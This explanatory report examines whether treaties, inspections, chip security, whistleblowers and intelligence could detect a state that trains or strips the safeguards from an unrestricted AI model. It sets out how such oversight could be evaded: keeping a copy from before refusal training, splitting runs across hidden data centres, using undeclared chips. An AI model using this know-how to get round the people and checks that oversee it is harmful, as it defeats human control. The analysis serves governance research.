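# Could any oversight regime detect a determined state building an unrestricted AI model?

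## What an unrestricted model is and what detecting one would mean

An unrestricted model is a capable artificial intelligence (AI) model that carries out any request its operator makes. Commercial models normally have safeguards, meaning training and filters that make them refuse certain requests, such as help with a biological weapon. A model may lack safeguards because its developer never added them or because someone later removed them. If a government secretly built or kept such a model, an oversight regime, meaning any set of rules with a means of checking compliance, would have to find it. The rules might come from domestic law, company audits or a treaty between states.

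Governments are a particular concern because people who refuse orders have long limited what governments can do. The research organisation Forethought gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis (*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*). Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, and that AI systems loyal to one person could end that dependence. One remedy Forethought favours is to build some refusals into the models governments use, so that they would not help stage a coup, but this can check those in power only if someone notices when the refusals have been removed.

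A government may also want fewer refusals for ordinary reasons. A model that refuses to process secret documents is of little use to an intelligence analyst. Finding an unrestricted model would therefore not prove that its owner planned to abuse it.

### How developers train a model and where safeguards enter

Most current AI models are neural networks, in which layers of simple processing units pass information to one another. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model and alter it.

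*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers arrive at those numbers. They first collect and clean a very large body of text, images or other data. In pre-training, they then expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model" with broad knowledge, which developers refine through fine-tuning, a further round of training that usually takes far less computation. They then combine the model with other software, release the system and monitor how people use it.

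Developers can add safeguards at each stage. Before training, they can filter dangerous material out of the data, a method that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied in *Deep Ignorance*. During fine-tuning, they can reward the model for refusing harmful requests. They can add separate programs to the finished model that block harmful questions or answers, and they can watch for misuse after release. Developers combine these layers because each can fail. In tests, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time, according to a 2025 update in the same series as Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

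Someone who holds a model's weights is in a much stronger position to remove its safeguards than an attacker who can only send requests. Filters and monitoring are separate from the model and work only while the operator chooses to run them. Refusal training does change the weights, but more training can change them again. The model's underlying abilities usually survive refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work by Jain and others, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and rarely alters the capabilities themselves.

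Researchers have looked for safeguards that would withstand this. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes attempts to delete chosen knowledge and skills from finished models, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. No method in the study met all three requirements, which were to work on a model that had already failed a safety test, resist later tampering and leave other skills intact. Filtering the data before training works better. Bengio and colleagues say it is ten times as effective as defences that developers add after training, though the model may lose some useful abilities. A model that never learned a subject may agree to a request about it but still answer badly.

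That protection works best against people who must start from someone else's model. A state with enough chips can train its own model on whatever data it likes, and no protection built into another developer's weights can prevent that.

### Three routes to an unrestricted model

The most expensive route is to train a model from scratch and never add safeguards. Training a model to refuse requests is an extra step, so skipping it saves work, but the state must still pay for the data, the pre-training and the fine-tuning that makes a model follow instructions. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Many governments could raise that much money, but fewer could get the necessary chips and specialists.

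A state can avoid most of that cost by removing the safeguards from a model it already holds. This takes negligible computation, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). The state might have developed the model in its own laboratories, bought or stolen the weights, or downloaded an open-weight model, whose weights are available to anyone. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Developers cannot recall open-weight models, because copies persist after the original download page is gone.

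Stealing a model's weights would give a state a stronger model. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of such theft. This is weak reassurance, since an intelligence service that succeeded would have little reason to announce it. Bengio and colleagues also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

The remaining route is to contract with a company for a less restricted version of its model. The United States offers the best-documented examples. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the former Department of Defense, told its officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and ordered them to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services.

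A usage policy is a customer's promise about what it will do with the model, while a safeguard affects what the model will do when asked. A contract can drop the policy without removing any refusals, or weaken the refusals while keeping the policy.

Companies have drawn this line in different places:

- Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* announced versions that "refuse less" when they handle classified information, after the same safety testing as the company's other models.
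- Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to a report by The Information that Axios relayed in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).
- OpenAI kept full control of its safeguards and would not supply models with "guardrails off", as it explained in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It added that other laboratories had reduced or removed safeguards for national security customers.

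These accounts show that a government can openly ask a company for fewer refusals and get some of what it asks for, though none describes a model that refuses nothing. When a government takes this route, the company knows what it supplied and so is a potential witness.

### The determined state

How hard an unrestricted model would be to find depends heavily on who is hiding it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat well-resourced states as the main threat to any agreement. A state's determination, as used here, has four parts.

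Chips come first, because a state that makes its own leaves no foreign supplier with a record of sales. Staff matter for a similar reason, because foreign employees and contractors can carry knowledge abroad. Legal secrecy is the power to classify a project and punish people who reveal it. The last part is patience, the willingness to accept a slower or more expensive project to lower the risk of exposure. A patient state may not need to steal a leading model if an open-weight model of similar strength is likely to appear within about a year.

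A self-sufficient state has its own chips, laboratories and staff, and can keep them secret. For example, a country might make AI chips in its own factories, have its army train models in a closed laboratory, and threaten citizens with prison if they talk.

A dependent state needs foreign chips, rented computing, outside companies or foreign staff. The US military depended in this way on the AI company Anthropic, even though the company was American. Anthropic refused to let it use the Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, as Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In response, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. A judge blocked one designation in August 2026, and an appeals court upheld the other in September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation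 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The company's refusal did not hold the military back for long. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to a senior official cited in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The same official called sole reliance on one model a mistake. The president had already signed a memorandum to prevent a repetition. Its orders, listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), were to take models from several vendors, adapt open-source technology, build high-security computing facilities, and ensure that no outside body can disable or modify a military AI system without approval. Dependence is therefore a matter of degree, and a rich state can reduce it within months where rival suppliers exist, although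 chip factories take far longer to build.

### Who would be looking

Domestic institutions, including legislatures, courts, public auditors and the press, watch their own government. Forethought considers them weak in this field, because the work is often classified and legislatures often lack access and technical capacity.

Regulators can demand documents and tests from a commercial developer, but a state laboratory may be beyond their reach, partly because of legal exemptions for national security. Companies can monitor their government customers, but Forethought doubts that they are well placed to do so, because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data. OpenAI is more confident about its own contract. The military uses its models only through the company's cloud, where OpenAI runs its own filters and has security-cleared staff involved. Such an arrangement gives a company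 some view of what its customer is doing, but only while the customer depends on the company's models.

States also watch each other. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes unilateral verification, in which a state relies on its own means, such as satellites and spies, from cooperative verification, in which the state under scrutiny helps to show that it is keeping the rules. Satellites can reveal the broad shape of another country's data centres and power supply, but Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably obtain detailed knowledge of each other's computing. They therefore place most of their hope in cooperation. However, the openness that proves compliance may also expose military secrets. A state hiding a model has a further reason to refuse to cooperate, and it can use the protection of secrets as its excuse.

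### Four meanings of detection

People use "detection" to mean at least four different things. The weakest is suspicion, where some evidence points to an unrestricted model but an innocent explanation is still possible.

Suspicion about a model can persist even when a document is available, as a dispute over an American contract shows. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. In it, the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the text was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract did not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told Biddle hours later to disregard the confirmation. Even a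 signed clause would show only what the buyer had asked for, and someone would still have to test the model to learn how often it refused.

Knowledge held by an intelligence service is stronger. An agency may be confident that a foreign laboratory has an unrestricted model because an agent there reported it or because the agency intercepted messages. Its government can act on this in private, by warning allies or confronting the other state, but may be unable to tell the public how it knows without losing the source.

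Proof that can be shown is evidence that outsiders can examine, such as authenticated records or inspection findings. Courts need it, and so do governments that want other countries to join sanctions. If an accusation rests on undisclosed intelligence, those countries can accept it only by trusting the accuser.

Timely detection means detection early enough for others to act before the violator has its advantage. It is separate from the other meanings of detection, because suspicion can arise in time but never be confirmed, and conclusive proof can come years too late. The time available depends on how the state obtains the model. Outsiders have up to three months to notice a three-month pre-training run while it is under way, but much less time to notice the removal of safeguards from an existing model. An estimate that a regime has, say, a 60% chance of detecting a violation means little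 until its author specifies which kind of detection, and by when.

### Building, possessing and using

Detection also depends on how the state obtains the model. Building one from scratch is a large industrial activity, and the verification schemes that Scher and Thiergart examine rely on that. Inspectors would first locate the chips and then establish that nobody had used them for a training run above an agreed size. Such a scheme addresses building from scratch, but it would do little to detect a state that strips the safeguards from a finished model, because that does not require a large training run.

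Having an unrestricted model is much harder to detect than building one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying it leaves the original unchanged.

Use lies somewhere between the two. A model must run on chips to do anything, and heavy use needs many of them. But the same chips and much the same software can run a model with or without safeguards. Scher and Thiergart consider use difficult to monitor because the monitors must know of every copy in operation. They suggest keeping the weights inside one data centre under tight security and monitoring that site closely. The plan depends on the owner wanting the weights to stay there, which is doubtful when the owner is the suspected state.

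Inspectors can test whether a particular model refuses dangerous requests, but they must also establish that it is the one the state really uses. Scher and Thiergart list this problem among the main difficulties of checking another country's AI. A state could keep a model with all its safeguards for inspection and an altered copy elsewhere, and inspectors would learn nothing about the altered copy by testing the other model.

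## The main views on whether a state would be caught

Researchers disagree about whether a state could keep such an altered copy secret. Some expect overlapping checks to expose it. Others think a self-sufficient state would almost always escape detection. A third view is that even a modest risk of exposure would deter most governments. Nearly all of this writing is about other violations, mainly the secret training of very large models, so the strength of each argument depends partly on which violation it was meant to address.

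### Layered checks would make cheating risky

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They asked how rival states could check each other's compliance with AI rules, even when one is determined to hide a violation. They considered only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months.

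Under one proposed scheme, each state declares its large computing clusters and what it does with them. Inspectors then check whether the state did the work it reported and whether that work obeyed the rules. They also look for undeclared computing, either on known clusters or on clusters the state never reported. If inspectors can settle all four questions, they can rule out a large-scale violation.

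Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks:

1. Security features in AI chips. The chips would run only approved system software and would sign records of the work they did.
2. Network taps. Separate devices would log a sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors would compare it with the declared work.
3. Analog sensors. These would measure physical signs of activity, such as power use, to show whether the declared work accounted for nearly all of it. Trusted computers would also rerun random parts of that work.
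4. Whistleblower programmes. Staff could report violations anonymously, with financial rewards and regular meetings with inspectors to make reporting easier.
5. Interviews. Inspectors would question staff and look for inconsistencies in their answers.
6. National intelligence. Agencies would use human sources, intercepted communications and hacking, none of which requires the suspected state's cooperation.

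Each layer covers all four questions, so one can back up another. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and financial audits too limited or too easy to evade, so they treat them only as supplements.

The case for an oversight regime begins with the fact that a large AI project needs many chips, which leave physical evidence, and many people, who know something about the work. Hiding one kind of evidence usually takes extra equipment or accomplices, which creates more evidence elsewhere. For example, a state that wanted to defeat the checks built into its chips might have to alter a chip's design, and many of the manufacturer's employees would normally know about that. Any one layer of oversight could expose the project, so the state would have to defeat them all.

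Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They compare the methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but few holes go all the way through the stack. For instance, customs records don't cover chips that a state makes for itself, but inspectors at its factories could count them. The argument is limited, however, because only five of the ten methods work without the suspected state's consent or an agreement on hardware, and factory inspections are not among them.

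Some experimental evidence supports the view that hiding a training run takes substantial extra resources. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test that looks for disguised training in a data centre's power use. The test caught most long disguised runs within a day. The most successful disguise still went undetected after a day about one time in seven, but the operator needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model.

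Harack and colleagues are more cautious about what states can verify now. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work. Their judgements vary widely with the kind of agreement.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
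|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

One way to detect violations at data centres would be to install purpose-built monitoring hardware and build a shared data centre, inspected by both sides, where they could run tests without revealing secrets. That work is unfinished. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms varied in maturity and still needed research and testing.

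Baker and colleagues also qualify their optimism. They expect that states could get around the three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. Current AI chips may have security flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture, and replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

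A regime is also only about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors had a 90% chance of noticing forbidden work on a declared cluster but a 20% chance of finding a hidden one. A rational cheater would build the hidden cluster and face a roughly 20% chance of being caught.

### A self-sufficient state would almost always escape

The opposing case has four premises:

1. The state is its own regulator. The officials who would investigate a violation work for the government that ordered it.
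2. No foreign supplier can report the state, because it does not need one.
3. The act is small. Removing the safeguards from a finished model takes little computing and few people.
4. Disclosure is a crime, so a witness who speaks risks prison.

If all four conditions hold, there is no independent audit or foreign sales record, little for a sensor to measure, and probably no witness willing to come forward. Foreign intelligence agencies would be the main remaining threat to secrecy, and they would have to learn about a small group of people and a set of files.

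Dodge and Hochberg (2026) come closest to holding this view in full. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, opposes any AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. They call verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime". The same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory", so inspectors have no equivalent of missiles to count. Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to ignore rules that American courts would enforce against American companies. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing the verification argument, based on a conversation with one of them.

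Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion requires. They cite fraud charges in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of public tender documents that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. Both cases show that buyers can get around export controls, but also that outsiders can discover it. These buyers needed foreign hardware and so left records with other people. A self-sufficient state would leave fewer, so these cases are little guide to how often such a state would succeed.

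Sceptics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons support the premise about suppliers. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* addresses proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. It argues that nuclear controls work because a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, and governments can restrict access to both. It considers advanced chips the nearest equivalent in AI, but argues that a few companies' dominance of chip-making is temporary and that trained models are easy to copy. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes a related argument that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a generally usable and improvable capability. A state that starts from an open-weight model benefits from such a release.

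The nuclear comparison fails in another way for unrestricted models. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the IAEA's core task as detecting the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time. Inspectors can measure uranium, but a model's weights can take up the same storage space with or without safeguards, so there is no missing quantity to find.

Even Scher, a leading advocate of verification at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts that some activities are too small to find. MIRI has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence, yet Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls a cluster with the power of about eight H100 chips "effectively undetectable". The remark concerns research into better algorithms, but the same limit would apply to any other work that fits on so few chips.

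*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. If domestic control is weak even when a government wants it to work, it will be weaker still when the government itself is breaking the rules.

Advocates of a superintelligence treaty often hear the objection that China always breaks its agreements, so it would sign, start a covert project and never be caught. They reply by treating detection and deterrence as separate problems. On detection, they argue that a superintelligence project would need many chips, whose production depends on a handful of companies. It would also need rare skills, so inspectors could concentrate on a fairly small group of researchers. Some chips would escape monitoring, but advocates hope they would be too few for a serious project. On deterrence, they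 argue that governments that feared human extinction would accept intrusive inspections and threaten to destroy the computing facilities of any state that refused them.

This is a reasonable reply to the fear of secret superintelligence, though it depends on political will that its advocates admit does not yet exist. It is much less convincing for the removal of safeguards, which requires neither a huge stock of chips nor the world's best researchers. Other governments also seem unlikely to threaten to bomb a data centre because a model there doesn't refuse harmful requests.

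The argument that a state would almost certainly avoid detection is strongest if only a few people use the model. A government that wanted AI to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse orders would have to run it on a large scale. That would require more chips and give more people a chance to notice what the model was willing to do.

### A modest chance of exposure is enough

Another view is that checks would often fail but could still deter a state from cheating. On this view, a government weighs what it would gain by cheating against what it would lose if others found out. The loss could be very large, and no government can be sure that every employee will stay silent and every message will stay private. Even a modest chance of exposure could therefore be enough to deter a state, provided the expected loss exceeded the gain.

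Parts of this argument appear in work on much larger violations. Baker and colleagues list penalties that states might impose for serious breaches of an AI agreement, including sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or military attacks. Because these penalties would hurt both sides, they hope the threat alone would be enough to deter violations.

Scher informally estimates that making advanced AI research a crime might reduce the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its earlier level, because researchers would fear prison and investors would withdraw. Scher calls the figure speculative. It also depends on people fearing the law, whereas employees of a secret state project would be following government orders and might face prison for revealing them.

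Deterrence also depends on how much a state would gain. The AI Frontiers essay contends that a nuclear weapon changes a state's position as soon as the state has one, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. If so, a state that already has a capable model with safeguards would gain only somewhat more by removing them, and a fairly small penalty might be enough to deter it. But other governments might hesitate to impose even a small penalty for what looked like a minor offence.

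A state caught violating an agreement may not face serious consequences. Dodge and Hochberg point to the Treaty of Versailles, which limited German armaments after the First World War. The other parties knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to enforce it, so detection did not deter Germany.

The penalty for having an unrestricted model is even less certain because governments have not agreed that having one is wrong. The United States has openly asked companies for models with fewer refusals. Evidence that another state had done the same would probably cause little outrage unless both states had first accepted a rule against it.

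A chance of detection high enough to deter a state from cheating may still be too low to reassure its rivals. A 30% chance of being caught might persuade a cautious leader not to cheat, but a rival government might focus on the 70% chance that cheating would go undetected and build its own unrestricted model as a precaution. Panda warns designers of AI verification against worst-case thinking, but adds that governments find the worst cases harder to dismiss when the possible consequences are more serious.

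### Most research on verification concerns large training runs

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Four set limits on computing and ban training outright above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Only two have rules for further training of a finished model. One bans such training above 10^23 FLOP, and the other requires a licence for changes that make a model more capable. Removing safeguards would probably fall outside both rules, because it takes so little computation and need not make the model more capable.

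Other work has a similar focus. Wasil and colleagues chose their ten methods to detect unauthorised training and data centres, and they say simple energy measurements may reveal only large violations. The power test also looked for long training runs. Only eight of the 28 ways Scher lists to verify limits on AI research deal specifically with covert projects. Most of the others help inspectors monitor organisations or chips that a state has already declared.

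Baker and colleagues mention the removal of safeguards as one reason inspectors might want to know a model's training history, but they do not claim their scheme would detect it. They think only two of their six layers, the security features in chips and the network taps, might detect small-scale use of an advanced model. Too few people would be involved for whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence to be reliable, and the activity could fall within the sensors' margin of error. For example, if sensors at a site with 5,000 chips were accurate to within 1%, they could miss the work of 50 chips.

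The two layers that might still work are poorly suited to a self-sufficient state. Chip features are useful only if inspectors trust the chips, and this state designs and makes its own. Network taps require the state to let outsiders attach equipment to its computers, including any it has not declared.

Some of the research does apply to unrestricted models, including those a state did not train from scratch. Baker and colleagues' scheme would cover a state's use of an unrestricted model on thousands of chips, and an agreement could require inspectors to check the model's filters.

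### Where the views part

Detection depends largely on how much evidence the removal of safeguards leaves. Koopmanschap and Barten found that smaller facilities produce fewer physical signs and less information of other kinds, since they use less power, employ fewer people and attract less attention. If altering a model requires only a small site, sensors and satellites will help little, and detection will depend mainly on people.

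Views also differ on hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that verification works only if inspectors can find them, because inspectors would otherwise see only the computing that a state chooses to show. They are fairly optimistic about tracking new chips because a few companies dominate production, but that concentration is less helpful for tracking a state with its own factories. The number of existing chips that outsiders cannot account for is also disputed.

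Supporters of layered checks assume that inspectors will get access, which sceptics doubt. AMC Insights (2026), an Uppsala University publication, drew on past arms control agreements to identify depth of access as one of two variables that determine whether verification can work when cheating is most likely. A legal right of access may not be enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states demand short-notice inspections of any site in a member country, but Scher notes that no state has ever used that power.

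The argument about insiders depends on how many people must know about the project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but removing safeguards from an existing model would take far fewer people. AI systems may also replace some of the engineers who could have reported a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest training those systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that behaviour along with the other safeguards, although the people who did so would be possible witnesses.

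The chance of detection also depends on whether the layers fail independently. Baker and colleagues describe them as largely independent, which would make several weak checks much stronger together. But a small, loyal team working under strict secrecy laws would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence all at once, so those three layers would add much less than three independent ones.

The views also differ on what would happen after a state was caught, which the technical literature mostly does not address. Koopmanschap and Barten cover only detection, and Baker and colleagues do not analyse enforcement in depth. For ambiguous evidence, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification, then moving on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. Each step takes time, and a state altering an existing model may need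 very little time.

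## What traces the removal of safeguards leaves

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much time and equipment a state would need to alter a model.

### The computation needed to alter a model

Training a neural network takes about 6 × parameters × tokens floating-point operations (FLOP). Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how the parameters should change. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these "active" parameters count in the formula.

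Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a state trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on a further 10 million tokens:

6 × 100,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP

An H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, it would finish this job in a little over four hours. But a model this large would not fit in one chip's memory, so the operator would split the work among several. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about 16 minutes.

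The most detailed treaty draft sets its limits far above this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published the draft for MIRI in November 2025. It has four main numerical limits:

- It bans training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- It bans further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP.
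- States must report any training above 10^22 FLOP in advance and get inspectors' approval. Smaller runs need neither.
- States must declare any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s.

The illustrative job uses about 1/17,000 of the compute allowed for further training and about 1/1,700 of the amount at which a state must report it. The figure of 10 million tokens is an assumption, but even with 1,000 times as many, the job would take only 6 × 10^21 FLOP and the state would not have to report it.

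Scher and colleagues left this gap deliberately. They want to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, so they set the limit to prevent large modifications of existing models. They counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, so Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from using them.

A treaty limit as low as 6 × 10^18 FLOP would cover almost anything run on one chip for an afternoon, including a student's experiment. Inspectors would have to monitor nearly every AI chip in a country to enforce it. Scher and colleagues already expect the 16-chip rule to be challenging to enforce, because small clusters are hard to find.

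### The computation needed to train a model from scratch

Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, takes far more computation. For example, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days, again at 40% of their top speed, would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, or 50 million times as many as the illustrative alteration.

An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of the chips alone would need about 70 megawatts, roughly the average demand of more than 50,000 American homes. They would fill about 12,500 eight-chip servers, which would need large buildings, cooling equipment and a heavy-duty grid connection. Removing the safeguards would use about three kilowatt-hours, which an electric oven can use in an hour or two.

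A state content with a weaker model could use much less computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. About 1,300 H100s could do that in 90 days. The table compares the three projects and includes Scher and colleagues' rough judgement of how easy it would be to find a data centre of each size.

| Project | Computation | H100s needed | Ease of finding that many chips |
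|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a finished model (illustration) | 6 × 10^18 FLOP | 1 for about 4 hours | Very hard: finding even 100 may be quite difficult |
| Train a model of DeepSeek-R1's size | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,300 for 90 days | Unclear at around 1,000 |
| Train a frontier model (illustration) | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 for 90 days | Easy |

Even the largest project may not stay easy to find. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could divide a training run among, for example, 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, and they think it could probably hide clusters of that size. They give 30% as an example of the extra cost, which a government could easily afford.

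Training also becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, a model that now takes 100,000 chips to train would take about 1,200 of the same kind. The large footprint of training from scratch is therefore specific to the newest models, and training a model of the same ability later would leave a smaller one.

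### Why there may be no removal to find

A state that trains its own model does not need to remove safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse requests late in development, after it has gained most of its abilities, so they first have a capable model with few or no refusals. The state can keep a copy of that version without any extra computation.

Inspectors would then be looking for something that the developer did not do. They might have some evidence if the training run was declared. Under the scheme Baker and colleagues propose, a state would declare its models' weights, training data and training code, and inspectors would check these declarations with technology that kept the contents confidential. They could tell whether the data included examples of refusals. But a state could complete the refusal training, declare all of it truthfully and still keep a copy of the model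 from before that training. The scheme's searches would not cover this stored copy, because they would look only for large undeclared clusters and large undeclared uses of computing.

Testing the model a state presents has a similar weakness. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to show that a tested model is the same as one in use. A secure area of the chip computes a "hash", a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights or the software. The chip signs the hash, and an inspector compares the hash from the test with the hash from everyday operation. More detailed records could show whether one model was a slightly modified version of another.

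Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the basic method was one to four years from being ready, and doubted that existing chips were secure enough to withstand a state. Even a perfect version would compare only the copies that inspectors could reach, so the hashes would still match if the state kept another copy on an undeclared computer.

### Tracking copies of the weights

Inspectors could close this gap if they knew where every copy of a model was and ensured that each one had the agreed oversight. Scher and Thiergart consider four ways to keep track of every running copy.

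The simplest option is to confine the weights to one or a few tightly guarded data centres. Scher and Thiergart think this could take one to five years to develop. The security would have to stop the host country's own staff from taking a copy, so other countries would need to help run it.

The weights could also be encrypted so that only certain chips could read them. Inspectors would then need to watch only those chips. But someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its secret key, and a state has physical access to every chip on its territory.

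A more speculative method would divide the model itself. A monitored data centre would run one small but essential part of it, such as a single layer of the network, and other computers would run the rest. Nobody could use the model without the monitored site unless they worked out what the missing part did or trained a replacement.

The last method would restrict nearly all the world's AI chips to running approved models. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take two to six years. They think it would probably be infeasible for a model that could run on ordinary consumer hardware.

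All four methods have to be in place before the first uncontrolled copy exists. They cannot recall a model that is already public, and they don't work against a state that trained a model in secret and never submitted it to the controls. They are better suited to a new model that several countries develop or guard together. Similarly, Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous.

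### Acquiring the weights

Supporters of oversight can reply that altering a model is a small part of a larger project. The state must first obtain a capable model, and will then usually want to adapt it to military or police work, run it for many users and act on the results. These steps leave more evidence than altering the model does, and outsiders have already noticed some of them.

Developers can obtain a stronger model through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' joint advisory (2026), the companies made millions of requests to the models and extracted billions of tokens. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably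 aware of it.

Such a campaign could easily stay under a limit on computation. Training the illustrative model on 5 billion tokens of another model's output would take 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a third of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. The requests were visible because they arrived at American companies' servers.

In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to the legal and policy journal Just Security, but no one stopped them. DeepSeek-R1 was released in January 2025. The disclosures documenting industrial-scale distillation came in February 2026, more than a year too late to count as timely detection.

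A state that used only its own models and data would send no requests to foreign servers, so it would not leave this evidence. Neither would a state that started from an open-weight model, which would also need no secret training run. The download would attract little attention. Scher and colleagues note that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, had 8 million users in April 2025.

The state would give up some capability but, if recent measurements are right, less than it would have a few years ago. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score matched one that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

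Other comparisons find a somewhat larger gap:

- The research group Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January.
- In computer hacking and defence, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap in the same field at four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
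- *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private.

The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that some published scores overstate how capable open-weight models are. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so open-weight models could be further behind the best private models.

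Even so, a gap of a few months gives a patient state reason to wait for an open-weight model instead of training its own. Suppose it began a secret three-month training run in December 2026 to match the best model then on sale. If the gap that Raschka measured held, an open-weight model of similar strength would appear at about the time the run ended. The state would have risked detection for months for little benefit. A secret run would make more sense for a state that wanted to stay ahead of the public frontier, needed unusual abilities or feared that companies would stop releasing their weights.

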